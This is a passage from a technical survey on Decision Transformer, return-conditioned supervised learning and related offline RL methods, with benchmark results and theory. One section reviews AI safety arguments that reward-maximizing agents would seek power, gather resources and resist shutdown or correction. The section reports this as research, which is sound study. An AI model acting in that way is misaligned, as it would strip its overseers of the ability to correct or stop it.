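# Reinforcement learning recast as sequence modeling: Decision Transformer, Gato and the agents that followed

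## Background: the reward-maximizing agent and the next-token predictor

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward. Engineers first train language models to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, without using rewards. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers applied this method to RL problems. They wrote out recorded behavior as a sequence, trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to continue such sequences, and used its predictions of the next action to control a game character or a robot arm. An early example, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), proposed sequence prediction as a replacement for the usual RL algorithms. Gato, a single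 network from DeepMind, followed in 2022 and handled hundreds of tasks.

Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumed a machine that maximizes reward, and it was unclear how much of that reasoning applied to a machine that predicts what someone else would do.

### Reinforcement learning in five rooms

Picture a cleaning robot in a building whose five rooms form a ring, numbered 0 to 4, with a charger in room 0. At each step the robot moves to one of the two neighboring rooms, and every move earns a reward of −1. The run ends at the charger. (Chen and colleagues used a shortest-path task of this kind to introduce their method.)

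The room the robot occupies is the state, and a move to a neighboring room is an action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. One poor policy is to turn either way with probability one half. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete run. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Starting from room 2, the short route through room 1 has a return of −2, and the long route through rooms 3 and 4 has a return of −3. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as an instance of maximizing expected utility, the standard account of rational choice in economics.

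A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. For a robot that picks its direction at random, the value is −4 in the two rooms next to the charger and −6 in the two rooms farther away. From room 2, the robot can expect a return of −1 − 4 = −5 if it steps to room 1 and −1 − 6 = −7 if it steps to room 3. An action's advantage is the difference between its expected return and the state's average, here −6, so the step to room 1 has an advantage of 1. A robot that always takes the step with the higher advantage follows the shortest route to the charger, so accurate values for a bad policy can be enough to find a good one.

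Many RL methods estimate values without waiting for complete runs. They rely on the Bellman backup, which in its maximizing form reads

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (in the ring it can be 1), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. If every value starts at zero, three rounds of the backup give the two moves out of room 2 their correct values of −2 and −3, because each round carries information one room further from the charger.

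The "max" in the formula is the maximization. The formula also shows a technical weakness, because each estimate depends on the next one. When a neural network supplies the estimates, an error in one can spread to the others. Chen and colleagues cited this instability as one reason to look for a replacement.

### Learning from records

Learning by trial and error is much less acceptable in a hospital than in a simulator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, without collecting more. The goal is still a policy that earns the highest possible return when it runs. This is hard because doing better than the recorded behavior requires acting differently, so the learner has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had taken other actions, often in situations where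 the records hold little evidence.

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator, either a person or another program, took in each recorded state, without using rewards. If the records from the ring come from random walkers, a perfect clone also turns at random and averages −6 from room 2. A policy trained on the same records by a successful offline RL method averages −2, because the method uses the rewards to work out which recorded steps were good.

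A different problem arises when a clone of a good demonstrator reaches states missing from the records. If the demonstrator always walks from room 2 through room 1 to the charger, the records contain no visits to rooms 3 and 4. A clone that enters room 3 by mistake has no example to follow, and one mistake can lead to many more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound: a clone that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. At each step, the clone has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of leaving those states, and each departure can cause mistakes on up to $T$ further steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound allows ten mistakes, while 100 separate predictions at the same error rate would average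 0.1 mistakes.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the clone, has the demonstrator give the right action for each state the clone reached, adds those answers to the data, and trains the clone again. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, at least where the demonstrator could recover quickly from a mistake. The method requires the demonstrator to remain available during training.

Later theory suggests that the quadratic bound is a poor guide to the typical case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. They proved that the guarantee need not get worse as runs get longer, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range, the complexity of the policy class stays bounded, and the class contains the demonstrator's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari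 game, longer runs did not widen the gap between clone and demonstrator.

The condition about the demonstrator's policy is demanding. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model matches the demonstrator exactly, errors can grow with sequence length, and no objective that sums a loss over tokens avoids this in general. The problem can be worse in physical control, where actions can be continuous, such as the force on a joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems that are stable when left alone, but in which the error of any smooth, deterministic clone grows exponentially with the length of the run. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem in their simulations.

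### How a predictor comes to act

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list of symbols, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its self-attention layers combine information from different positions in the sequence, with weights that the network computes from the content. A mask hides the later positions, so the network cannot simply copy the answer. Predicting one token at a time loses nothing, because the chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into a product of such predictions:

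$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the tokens that actually occurred. A token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in the data. The loss does not depend on whether a sequence ended well or badly. For example, the tokens "room 2, left, room 1, left, room 0" describe a walk through the ring. In room 2, a model trained on random walks should give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each. These predictions are exactly right, but choosing moves with those probabilities is a bad way to reach the charger.

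Sampling lets the predictor act. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. With a chatbot, the drawn tokens form the reply. With the robot, the program sends the drawn token to the motors, waits for the robot to arrive, appends a token for the new room, and runs the model again to get the next action. The network computes just as it did in training, but its outputs now help determine its later inputs. Rohatgi and colleagues make the correspondence exact by treating the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token as the environment's response. Next-token training is then a special case of behavior cloning, and the results about compounding errors apply to it. The model's predictions also depend on what the input contains. Decision Transformer places a desired return in the sequence and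 predicts the actions that went with such returns in the data.

### The reward-maximizer picture

The reward-maximizer picture is the expectation that an advanced AI will be an agent that chooses whatever actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Both theory and recent engineering supported it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, the most intelligent agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealization of a reward maximizer with unlimited computing power. Deep RL, in which a neural network supplies the policy or the values, had learned Atari games from raw pixels by 2015, and in 2016 AlphaGo, which combined deep RL with search, defeated elite human players at Go. Richard Ngo's 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles*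 still describes an RL agent in a complex simulated world as the central example of an approach to general AI modeled on how human intelligence arose. Ngo argued that such training favors agents that plan over long periods, because they do better.

Many writers inferred from this picture that an agent that maximizes reward would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, whatever the reward is for. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and no agent can pursue a goal after someone has switched it off or given it a different one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". This idea is called instrumental convergence.

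Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved part of the inference in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or carry on and settle in any one of three others. If rewards are assigned to the four states at random, there is a three-in-four chance that the agent can reach the best one only by carrying on. The paper generalizes this kind of counting to show that in many environments where shutdown is possible, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The robot in the ring is an exception, because it loses a point for every move and so does best by ending the run as fast as it can.

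The theorem applies to optimal policies, which no training process is guaranteed to produce. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the shutdown result to trained agents, using the simplifying assumption that they learn some goal consistent with the rewards they received in training. Showing that agents avoid shutdown also doesn't show that they would disempower people. Turner and colleagues connect the two with a suggestion about resource accumulation, but, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects, they offer no extended argument for it.

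Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that general AI need not be an agent with a goal, along with the reply that competition would push developers to build agents anyway. Ngo could also imagine language models that answer questions beyond any human's knowledge while showing none of the traits of a goal-directed agent.

### Three places to look for optimization

Training an agent with a reward does not necessarily make it pursue reward. Ngo distinguishes the objective an agent was selected for from any goals of its own, and suggests that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two game-playing systems trained with RL, were probably competent without understanding that objective. Conversely, a system trained only to predict could end up steering toward outcomes. Knowing whether a system was trained with RL or prediction therefore tells us little about whether it pursues outcomes, and it is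 more useful to ask where in the system options are chosen by how well they score.

In training-time selection, the training process rewards some behavior, or keeps some data and discards the rest. Selection is explicit in an RL update and less obvious in data filtering. If an engineer deletes every walk from room 2 that took more than two moves and trains the robot to imitate the rest, the robot goes straight to the charger, even though the loss has no reward term. To measure the effect, one can train the same network on filtered and unfiltered records and compare the returns.

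Run-time selection happens while the system is in use. A program might sample twenty routes from the predictor, score each by its length, and follow the shortest. Levine and colleagues describe a related family of RL methods that learn only a model of how the environment responds, then use it to plan when they act. Switching off the search and letting the predictor act alone shows how much the search contributed to performance.

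The third possibility, learned planning, takes place within the network's own computation. Ngo quotes a definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Ngo doubts that "explicitly represented" is a clear notion for a brain, let alone a network, but expects that training would produce some kind of implicit planning even without a built-in world model. Researchers can test for planning by moving the charger to room 3, showing the robot where it is, and seeing whether the robot turns the new way or repeats its old route. A robot that has seen many charger positions in training might pass without planning, so researchers also look inside the network for a representation of rooms the robot hasn't entered yet, and check whether altering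 it changes the next move.

Put this way, the question about imitation and the reward-maximizer picture can be tested against evidence. If training on recorded behavior produces capable agents and there is little selection for outcomes in any of the three places, the picture becomes much less convincing. If the selection has only moved, the arguments about resources and correction must be applied where it now occurs, and they will be stronger in some places than in others. An engineer can read the scoring rule of a run-time search and turn the search off, but learned planning can't be turned off this way, and its objective may differ from the one that training selected for.

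## Decision Transformer: predicting actions from a desired return

A perfect clone of the random walkers in the ring takes six moves on average to get from room 2 to the charger, although some of the recorded walks took only two. Return conditioning uses the recorded rewards, which identify those short walks, by giving the model a desired return as an extra input. A program can then set this input to −2 to get the moves of the short walks.

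### Returns as commands

Three papers put forward this idea in December 2019, a year and a half before Decision Transformer. One of them, *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), proposed a network that takes a desired return and a time limit as a command and outputs an action, whereas a value function takes an action as input and estimates the return. Any past run can then serve as a training example, because it shows one way to earn the return it earned. So can any stretch of a run, which means a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

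Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Its core is a "behavior function", which for recorded data is a ratio of two counts:

$$B(a \mid s, R, h) = \frac{N_a(s,R,h)}{N(s,R,h)}$$

$N(s,R,h)$ is the number of recorded stretches that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and earn a return of $R$, and $N_a$ counts those that begin with action $a$. The experiments used only stretches that reach the end of a run. In the ring, every such stretch from room 2 with a return of −2 begins with a step to room 1, and every one with a return of −3 begins with a step to room 3. For a return of −4, the two first steps are equally common. No walk from room 2 earns −1, so for that command the formula divides zero by zero. A neural network trained to approximate the function will still produce an output,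 but its usefulness depends on how the network generalizes.

The loss compares predicted actions with recorded ones and contains no reward, so the agent's improvement came from the rest of the training procedure. During training, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring runs, asked the agent for returns between the average of the best runs and one standard deviation above it, added the new runs to the records, and repeated the process. In a lunar-landing game, upside-down RL did about as well as DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, and worse than A2C, which trains a policy and a value function together. It beat both in a game of dodging fireballs. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each run, the conventional algorithms became unstable or very slow, or failed, while upside-down RL kept much of its performance.

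Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, derived a similar method from an explicit maximization problem: find the behavior with the highest expected return whose KL divergence from the recorded behavior stays below a limit. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) The solution splits into two parts:

$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

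where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $Z$ its return, $p_\mu$ the distribution in the records, and $\beta$ a positive number that weakens the preference for high returns as it grows. The left-hand equation is pure imitation: among trajectories with a given return, behave as the records do. All of the improvement comes from the right-hand one, which shifts probability toward high returns. A return-conditioned network learns the imitation part, and something outside the loss has to choose the return.

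In their experiments on fixed datasets, the version that conditioned on returns did only about as well as plain behavior cloning. Conditioning on the advantage of each action worked better, but it requires a value function. Robotics researchers later returned to that variant.

### The algorithm

Chen and colleagues applied return conditioning to fixed datasets and replaced the small networks of 2019 with a transformer. They write each trajectory as a sequence of triples $(\hat R_t, s_t, a_t)$, one per step, with the return-to-go $\hat R_t$ before the state and action. The short walk in the ring becomes "−2, room 2, left, −1, room 1, left". They use returns-to-go instead of plain rewards because the model has to choose each action based on future rewards, which the mask would hide.

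The network reads the last $K$ steps as $3K$ tokens, one for each return, state and action. A learned layer turns each token into a vector, and the program adds a second vector that marks the time step. At the position of each state, the network predicts the action that followed. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions, such as joystick moves, and squared error for continuous ones. It covers only actions, and Chen and colleagues found no gain from also predicting states and returns. Without the return tokens, Decision Transformer would be ordinary behavior cloning with a memory of recent steps.

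To run the model, the user sets the first return. The model outputs an action, the environment answers with a reward and a new state, and the program lowers the target by the reward received:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

With a target of −2 in room 2, the model steps to room 1 and receives −1. The new target is −2 − (−1) = −1, so the model then steps to the charger. It never compares actions by their expected return. But the user has to know what return to ask for, and Chen and colleagues chose targets by hand. In Atari games they asked for the best return in the data or five times that. In most of the simulated robot tasks they asked for an expert's return, but for one robot, HalfCheetah, half of that worked better.

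### Shortest paths from random walks

The introductory example in the Decision Transformer paper shows how a model can learn to act well by imitating poor behavior. An agent must reach a goal node in a random directed graph of 20 nodes, and it loses one point for each step until it arrives. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, none from an expert.

For this example only, the model also predicts the return tokens, so it can estimate how long the rest of a walk is likely to be. Before drawing a path length $k$, the program multiplies the model's probability for it by $(T+1-k)^{10}$, where $T = 10$ is the maximum length. This weight is about 3.4 million times larger for a two-step path than for a nine-step one. If the model assigns essentially no probability to a length, the weighted probability stays near zero, so the program tends to draw the shortest length that seems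 feasible. The model then predicts an action to match that length.

The generated paths were nearly as short as the shortest possible ones. In some cases a random walk happened to contain the best route, and the model reproduced it. But 15.8% of the generated paths appeared in no training walk and joined pieces of several. The network only predicts how random walkers behave, so without the weighting, a model that had learned the data perfectly would wander as they did. The preference for short paths comes from a line of code applied when the model runs, so it is a form of run-time selection that acts on returns instead of actions.

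### The benchmark results

The experiments mainly compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method that learns values with Bellman backups and keeps its estimates low for actions missing from the data. For each Atari game, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps, which was 1% of the experience a DQN agent had gathered while learning the game. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a professional gamer.

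| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL in three games but scored far lower in Qbert. Its lead in Breakout is uncertain because its three training runs varied by 97.5 points. When the network was given only the current step, its score fell sharply, to 73.9 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

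The continuous-control tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) each have three datasets: runs of a mediocre policy, the full training history of such a policy, and a mixture of mediocre and expert runs. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain cloning.

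Decision Transformer also beat CQL in Key-to-Door, a grid world with three rooms in succession. The agent gets a reward for reaching the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random runs, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Bellman backups have to carry the value of the key back through every step between the door and the key, while attention can connect the two directly. But cloning only the successful runs reached 95.1%, so knowing which runs had succeeded was enough on this task.

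### Two figures for the same rival

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, a sequence model that searches over predicted trajectories. They list CQL at 77.6 on the nine D4RL tasks, ahead of Decision Transformer. Their Decision Transformer scores match those of Chen and colleagues on every dataset, so the two papers disagree only on CQL's scores.

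Both teams copied their CQL scores from earlier papers instead of running CQL on these tasks. Chen and colleagues used the original CQL paper, and Janner and colleagues used *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). D4RL had meanwhile gone through several versions. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the original CQL scores are for version 0 of the datasets and the Decision Transformer scores are for version 2, so the two may not be comparable. Janner and colleagues label their table version 2.

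About four fifths of the difference comes from two datasets, the training histories for Hopper and Walker. CQL scores 48.6 and 26.7 on them in the older figures, and 95.0 and 77.2 in the newer ones. Decision Transformer had its largest leads over CQL on the same two datasets. The figure of 77.6 is therefore the fairer comparison, and by that measure Decision Transformer did not beat the best value-based method on these tasks. It is still notable that a network with no value function came within three points. Even that margin is uncertain because, as *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) notes, most papers in this field report only three training runs per task, often too few to compare methods.

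### Is it filtered imitation?

If asking for a high return only makes the model copy the best runs, one could clone only those runs instead. Chen and colleagues tested this with "percentile behavior cloning", which keeps the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data by return. On eight datasets (the mediocre and training-history sets, with a reaching task added), cloning the top 10% did at least as well as Decision Transformer. It averaged 56.7, while they report 56.1 for Decision Transformer, although the eight scores they list for it average 54.9.

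On Atari it did far worse, as the last column of the table shows, probably because it had too little data. A tenth of the Atari records is only 50,000 steps of play from screen images, and in Breakout and Pong the clones improved steadily as the filter included more of the weaker play. Decision Transformer can use all the records to learn what the game looks like and how it responds to actions, and use the return token to distinguish good play from poor.

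Chen and colleagues add that choosing the best percentile requires trial runs in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. That is a fair objection to the filter, but their own method also requires choosing a target return. For HalfCheetah, they settled on half of expert level because it worked better.

Unlike a filtered clone, Decision Transformer can also play at a requested level. Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that the achieved return was highly correlated with it on every task and matched it almost exactly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Srivastava and colleagues had earlier measured a correlation of about 0.98 in the lunar-landing game. Taken on their own, these models do not fit the description of a reward maximizer, because they will score badly on request, at least within the range of their data.

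Chen and colleagues name one game, Seaquest, where asking the model for a higher return than any in its training data produced runs that beat the best return in that data. The result was modest, since the model's average score on Seaquest was 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100.

### One model for 41 games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games at once. The data was 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens, of play by DQN agents at every stage of learning. The model scored 126% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human is 100%, averaged after dropping the top and bottom quarters of scores. The play in the training data scored 101% on the same measure.

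Setting a target by hand for 41 games would be awkward, so Lee and colleagues had the model propose its own. They moved the return token to a place after the screen image and before the action, and trained the model to predict it. At each step of play, the program draws a return from

$$P(R_t \mid \text{expert}, \dots) \propto P_\theta(R_t \mid \dots)\, e^{\kappa R_t}$$

and the model then predicts an action to go with it. $P_\theta$ is the model's own forecast of how the game will go from here, given that its data include good players and bad ones. The exponential tilts the forecast toward high scores, and $\kappa$, set to 10, controls the tilt. This is the right-hand equation of Kumar and colleagues with $\kappa$ in place of $1/\beta$, applied afresh at every step. A cruder procedure worked about as well: draw 128 returns from the model and keep the highest.

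Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this selection by training the same architecture without return tokens. The resulting clone did worse in 31 of the 41 games. Among 40-million-parameter models, cloning the best 10% of the runs beat cloning all of them, but a Decision Transformer trained on all the runs beat both. Scarce data cannot explain this advantage, so the weaker runs seem to have taught the network something useful about the games.

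The network architecture also contributed. Return conditioning with a convolutional network beat CQL with the same kind of network, and the transformer did better still. Performance also rose steadily with model size, while other methods leveled off or improved slowly. Agents trained on a single game were still stronger overall. In BankHeist, the multi-game model scored 5 points, against about 1,070 for a DQN agent trained by playing all the games. Lee and colleagues were able to train each model only once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

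### Later comparisons

Tests on other tasks soon exposed weaknesses. Janner and colleagues list an average score of 11.8 for Decision Transformer on D4RL's AntMaze tasks, compared with 44.9 for CQL. In these tasks, there may be no recorded run that covers the whole route. Like other methods that condition only on return, Decision Transformer has trouble combining parts of different runs, and it can learn to imitate actions that earned a high return only by luck.

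How often rewards arrive also matters. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) compared the method with CQL and plain behavior cloning on D4RL, first with the original rewards and then with the whole reward moved to the last step. CQL was strongest with the original rewards, but Decision Transformer beat both other methods on nearly every dataset when the reward was delayed. Chen and colleagues had seen the same effect in Hopper, where delaying the reward cut CQL's score on the mixed expert data from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer still scored 107.3.

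*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) added the filtered clone missing from that comparison, a small ordinary network that imitates the top 10% of runs. With delayed rewards, the clone averaged 78.2 on the nine D4RL datasets, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of them. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, where the filter kept only successful runs, it succeeded 89% of the time, against 86% for Decision Transformer. These margins are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the safe reading is that the clone did equally well, using half the parameters and a third of the training time.

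Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when the only reward comes at the end, the return token indicates only whether a run was good or bad, and filtering the data provides the same information. However, Decision Transformer did worse when they trained it on the filtered data alone, scoring 72.9, so it had been learning something from the poor runs. They conclude that the method is rarely preferable for robot tasks in which the network receives exact positions and velocities. This conclusion doesn't cover games played from images, where Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found filtered cloning weaker.

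The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups return filtering and reward conditioning together as reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Other researchers have brought back value functions, and Omori and colleagues point to a 2024 variant that adds them to Decision Transformer and consistently outperforms the original on D4RL. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, who also co-wrote Decision Transformer, uses conditioning to aid ordinary RL. The agent gathers experience under one reward function, and the program recomputes the rewards for that experience under altered versions of the function. The network receives the version as an input and learns from all of them, which improved its performance on the original task and let users adjust its behavior afterwards. Here the input specifies what counts as reward, and a conventional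 RL algorithm maximizes it.

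## Why asking for a high return differs from maximizing it

Decision Transformer scored well in games and simulated robot tasks where the same action nearly always has the same effect. When chance plays a larger part, asking for the highest return in the records can produce worse play than asking for a modest one. Unlimited data and a perfect network would not prevent this, because the problem comes from what the model is trained to predict.

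### The policy that return conditioning learns

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out that policy in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the recorded policy took action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\beta(g \mid s,a)$ the probability that a return of $g$ then followed. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model that receives $g$ as its target acts with probabilities

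$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

Conditioning on a return gives the old policy, with each action's probability reweighted by how likely that action made the requested return. The ratio of counts in upside-down RL approaches this reweighted probability as the number of records grows.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The recorded player tried both equally often. If the user requests a return of 10, the safe action gets a weight of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the gamble gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 0.05, gives the gamble a probability of 1, so the model gambles every time and gets an average return of 1. It correctly predicts which action the player took before a return of 10, since only the gamble can produce that return. A value-based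 method would compare the two average returns, 5 and 1, and choose the safe action.

Here the user could fix the problem by requesting 5. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no request works. With numbers filled in, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise, both return 0. The recorded player chose the good action only 10% of the time. On a request for 1, the good action gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and the bad one 0.9 × 0.1. These weights are equal, so the model picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. That is better than the recorded player's average of 0.18 but well short of the 0.9 it would average by always choosing the good action. Requesting 0, the only other possible return, gives a worse result.

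### What a guarantee requires

Return conditioning does come with a guarantee, under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that each step departs from its usual result with probability at most $\epsilon$. The records must cover the request: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of runs earned exactly the requested return. And the target must be consistent, falling by the reward received at each step, as Decision Transformer's does. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and a run lasts $H$ steps, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that

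$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $f(s_1)$ is the return requested at the start and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return achieved. With no randomness after the start, the right-hand side is zero, so a user who requests the best possible return gets it, provided the records contain it.

The term $1/\alpha$ appears because luck can account for a large share of the runs that earned a rare return. With 20 steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in 10,000, the shortfall is at most 0.48 if a tenth of the recorded runs earned the requested return. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is about 40, which is useless when the largest possible return is 20. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in 2026, still lists these conditions as limitations that methods based on Bellman backups do not share.

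Coverage can fail badly even in a deterministic environment. In another example, an agent first chooses between a rich route, where each correct action earns 1, and a poor route, where each earns 0.5. On either route, one wrong action ends the earnings. The recorded policy acts correctly 10% of the time on the rich route and 50% of the time on the poor one. A return of $k$ requires $k$ correct actions in a row on the rich route, which has a probability of about $0.1^k$. The poor route requires $2k$ correct actions, but the probability is higher, at about $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Asking for any positive return that the poor route can reach therefore favors the poor route.

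Only requesting a return above $H/2$ rules out that route, and a run has such a return with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. For 20 steps, that is at most one run in ten billion. The data needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run, whereas a value-based method needs only enough examples of each individual step.

The same weakness appeared with real networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks on a plane with a small rewarding region in the middle and a larger ring of penalties around it. Walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained, so few if any had a positive return. Neither of the return-conditioned methods they tried learned to achieve a positive return. When they replaced the penalties with a reward that rose gradually toward the goal, both methods performed well.

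Value-based methods have trouble with sparse data. On 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods in the comparison, one of which was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods improved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend return conditioning for nearly deterministic tasks with good data, but think it is unlikely to solve offline RL in general.

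### Joining parts of different runs

In offline RL, stitching means combining parts of several recorded runs into a better run than any of them. Suppose some runs start at A, and half of these pass through a junction M, where they always turn left and earn nothing. Other runs start at B, pass through M, turn right and earn 1. The best plan from A is to go to M and turn right, but no recorded run from A does this.

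A Bellman backup finds this plan in two rounds. The first uses the runs from B to assign a value of 1 to turning right at M, and the second gives the same value to the step from A to M. Return conditioning instead labels each whole run with its return, which is 0 for every run from A. Asking for a return of 1 at A therefore makes the formula divide zero by zero, and asking for 0 reproduces the old behavior. Raising the target to 1 on arrival at M would help a network that gets the current state but no history. A transformer's input also includes the start at A, and no run with that history turned right.

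Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to combine parts of different runs by generalizing. Their records included runs that went up from the start without reaching the goal, and runs that reached it from the left side. A simple return-conditioned network combined the two almost as well as the value-based methods did, but Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added runs that went right from the start, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common first move, which happened to lead toward the goal.

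Chen and colleagues' shortest-path example doesn't contradict this, although some of its generated paths did join pieces of several walks. A random walker's next step doesn't depend on how it arrived, so a walker could have taken any of the joined paths, and with enough data each would have appeared in the records. By contrast, the runs from A would never contain a right turn at M, however many the researchers collected.

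Liu, Yang and colleagues proposed a partial fix in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025). At every step, their method sets the target to an estimate of the best return-to-go that any recorded run achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting the reward received from the previous target. At M the target would be 1 and the agent would turn right. At A the best recorded return is still 0, so the first move stays random and the agent succeeds half the time. They also prove that a version that looks several steps ahead when setting the target can find the best policy the data support.

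On the nine D4RL tasks, the method raised the average score of a simple return-conditioned network from 58.2, with the best of three fixed targets, to 66.9. It raised Decision Transformer's average only from 74.7 to 76.5, while a method that also uses learned values scored 89.8. It would still gamble in the example above, because it would request the best recorded return, which is 10. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for stochastic environments, but it measures the shortfall against a policy that always requests the best recorded return, and that policy would gamble here too. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, also from 2025, improves stitching more directly by adding a maximized value estimate to the supervised method.

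### Separating skill from luck

The smallest example in *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) is a gambling problem with three actions. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training data contains all three actions equally often. Among the runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took that gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages −0.17.

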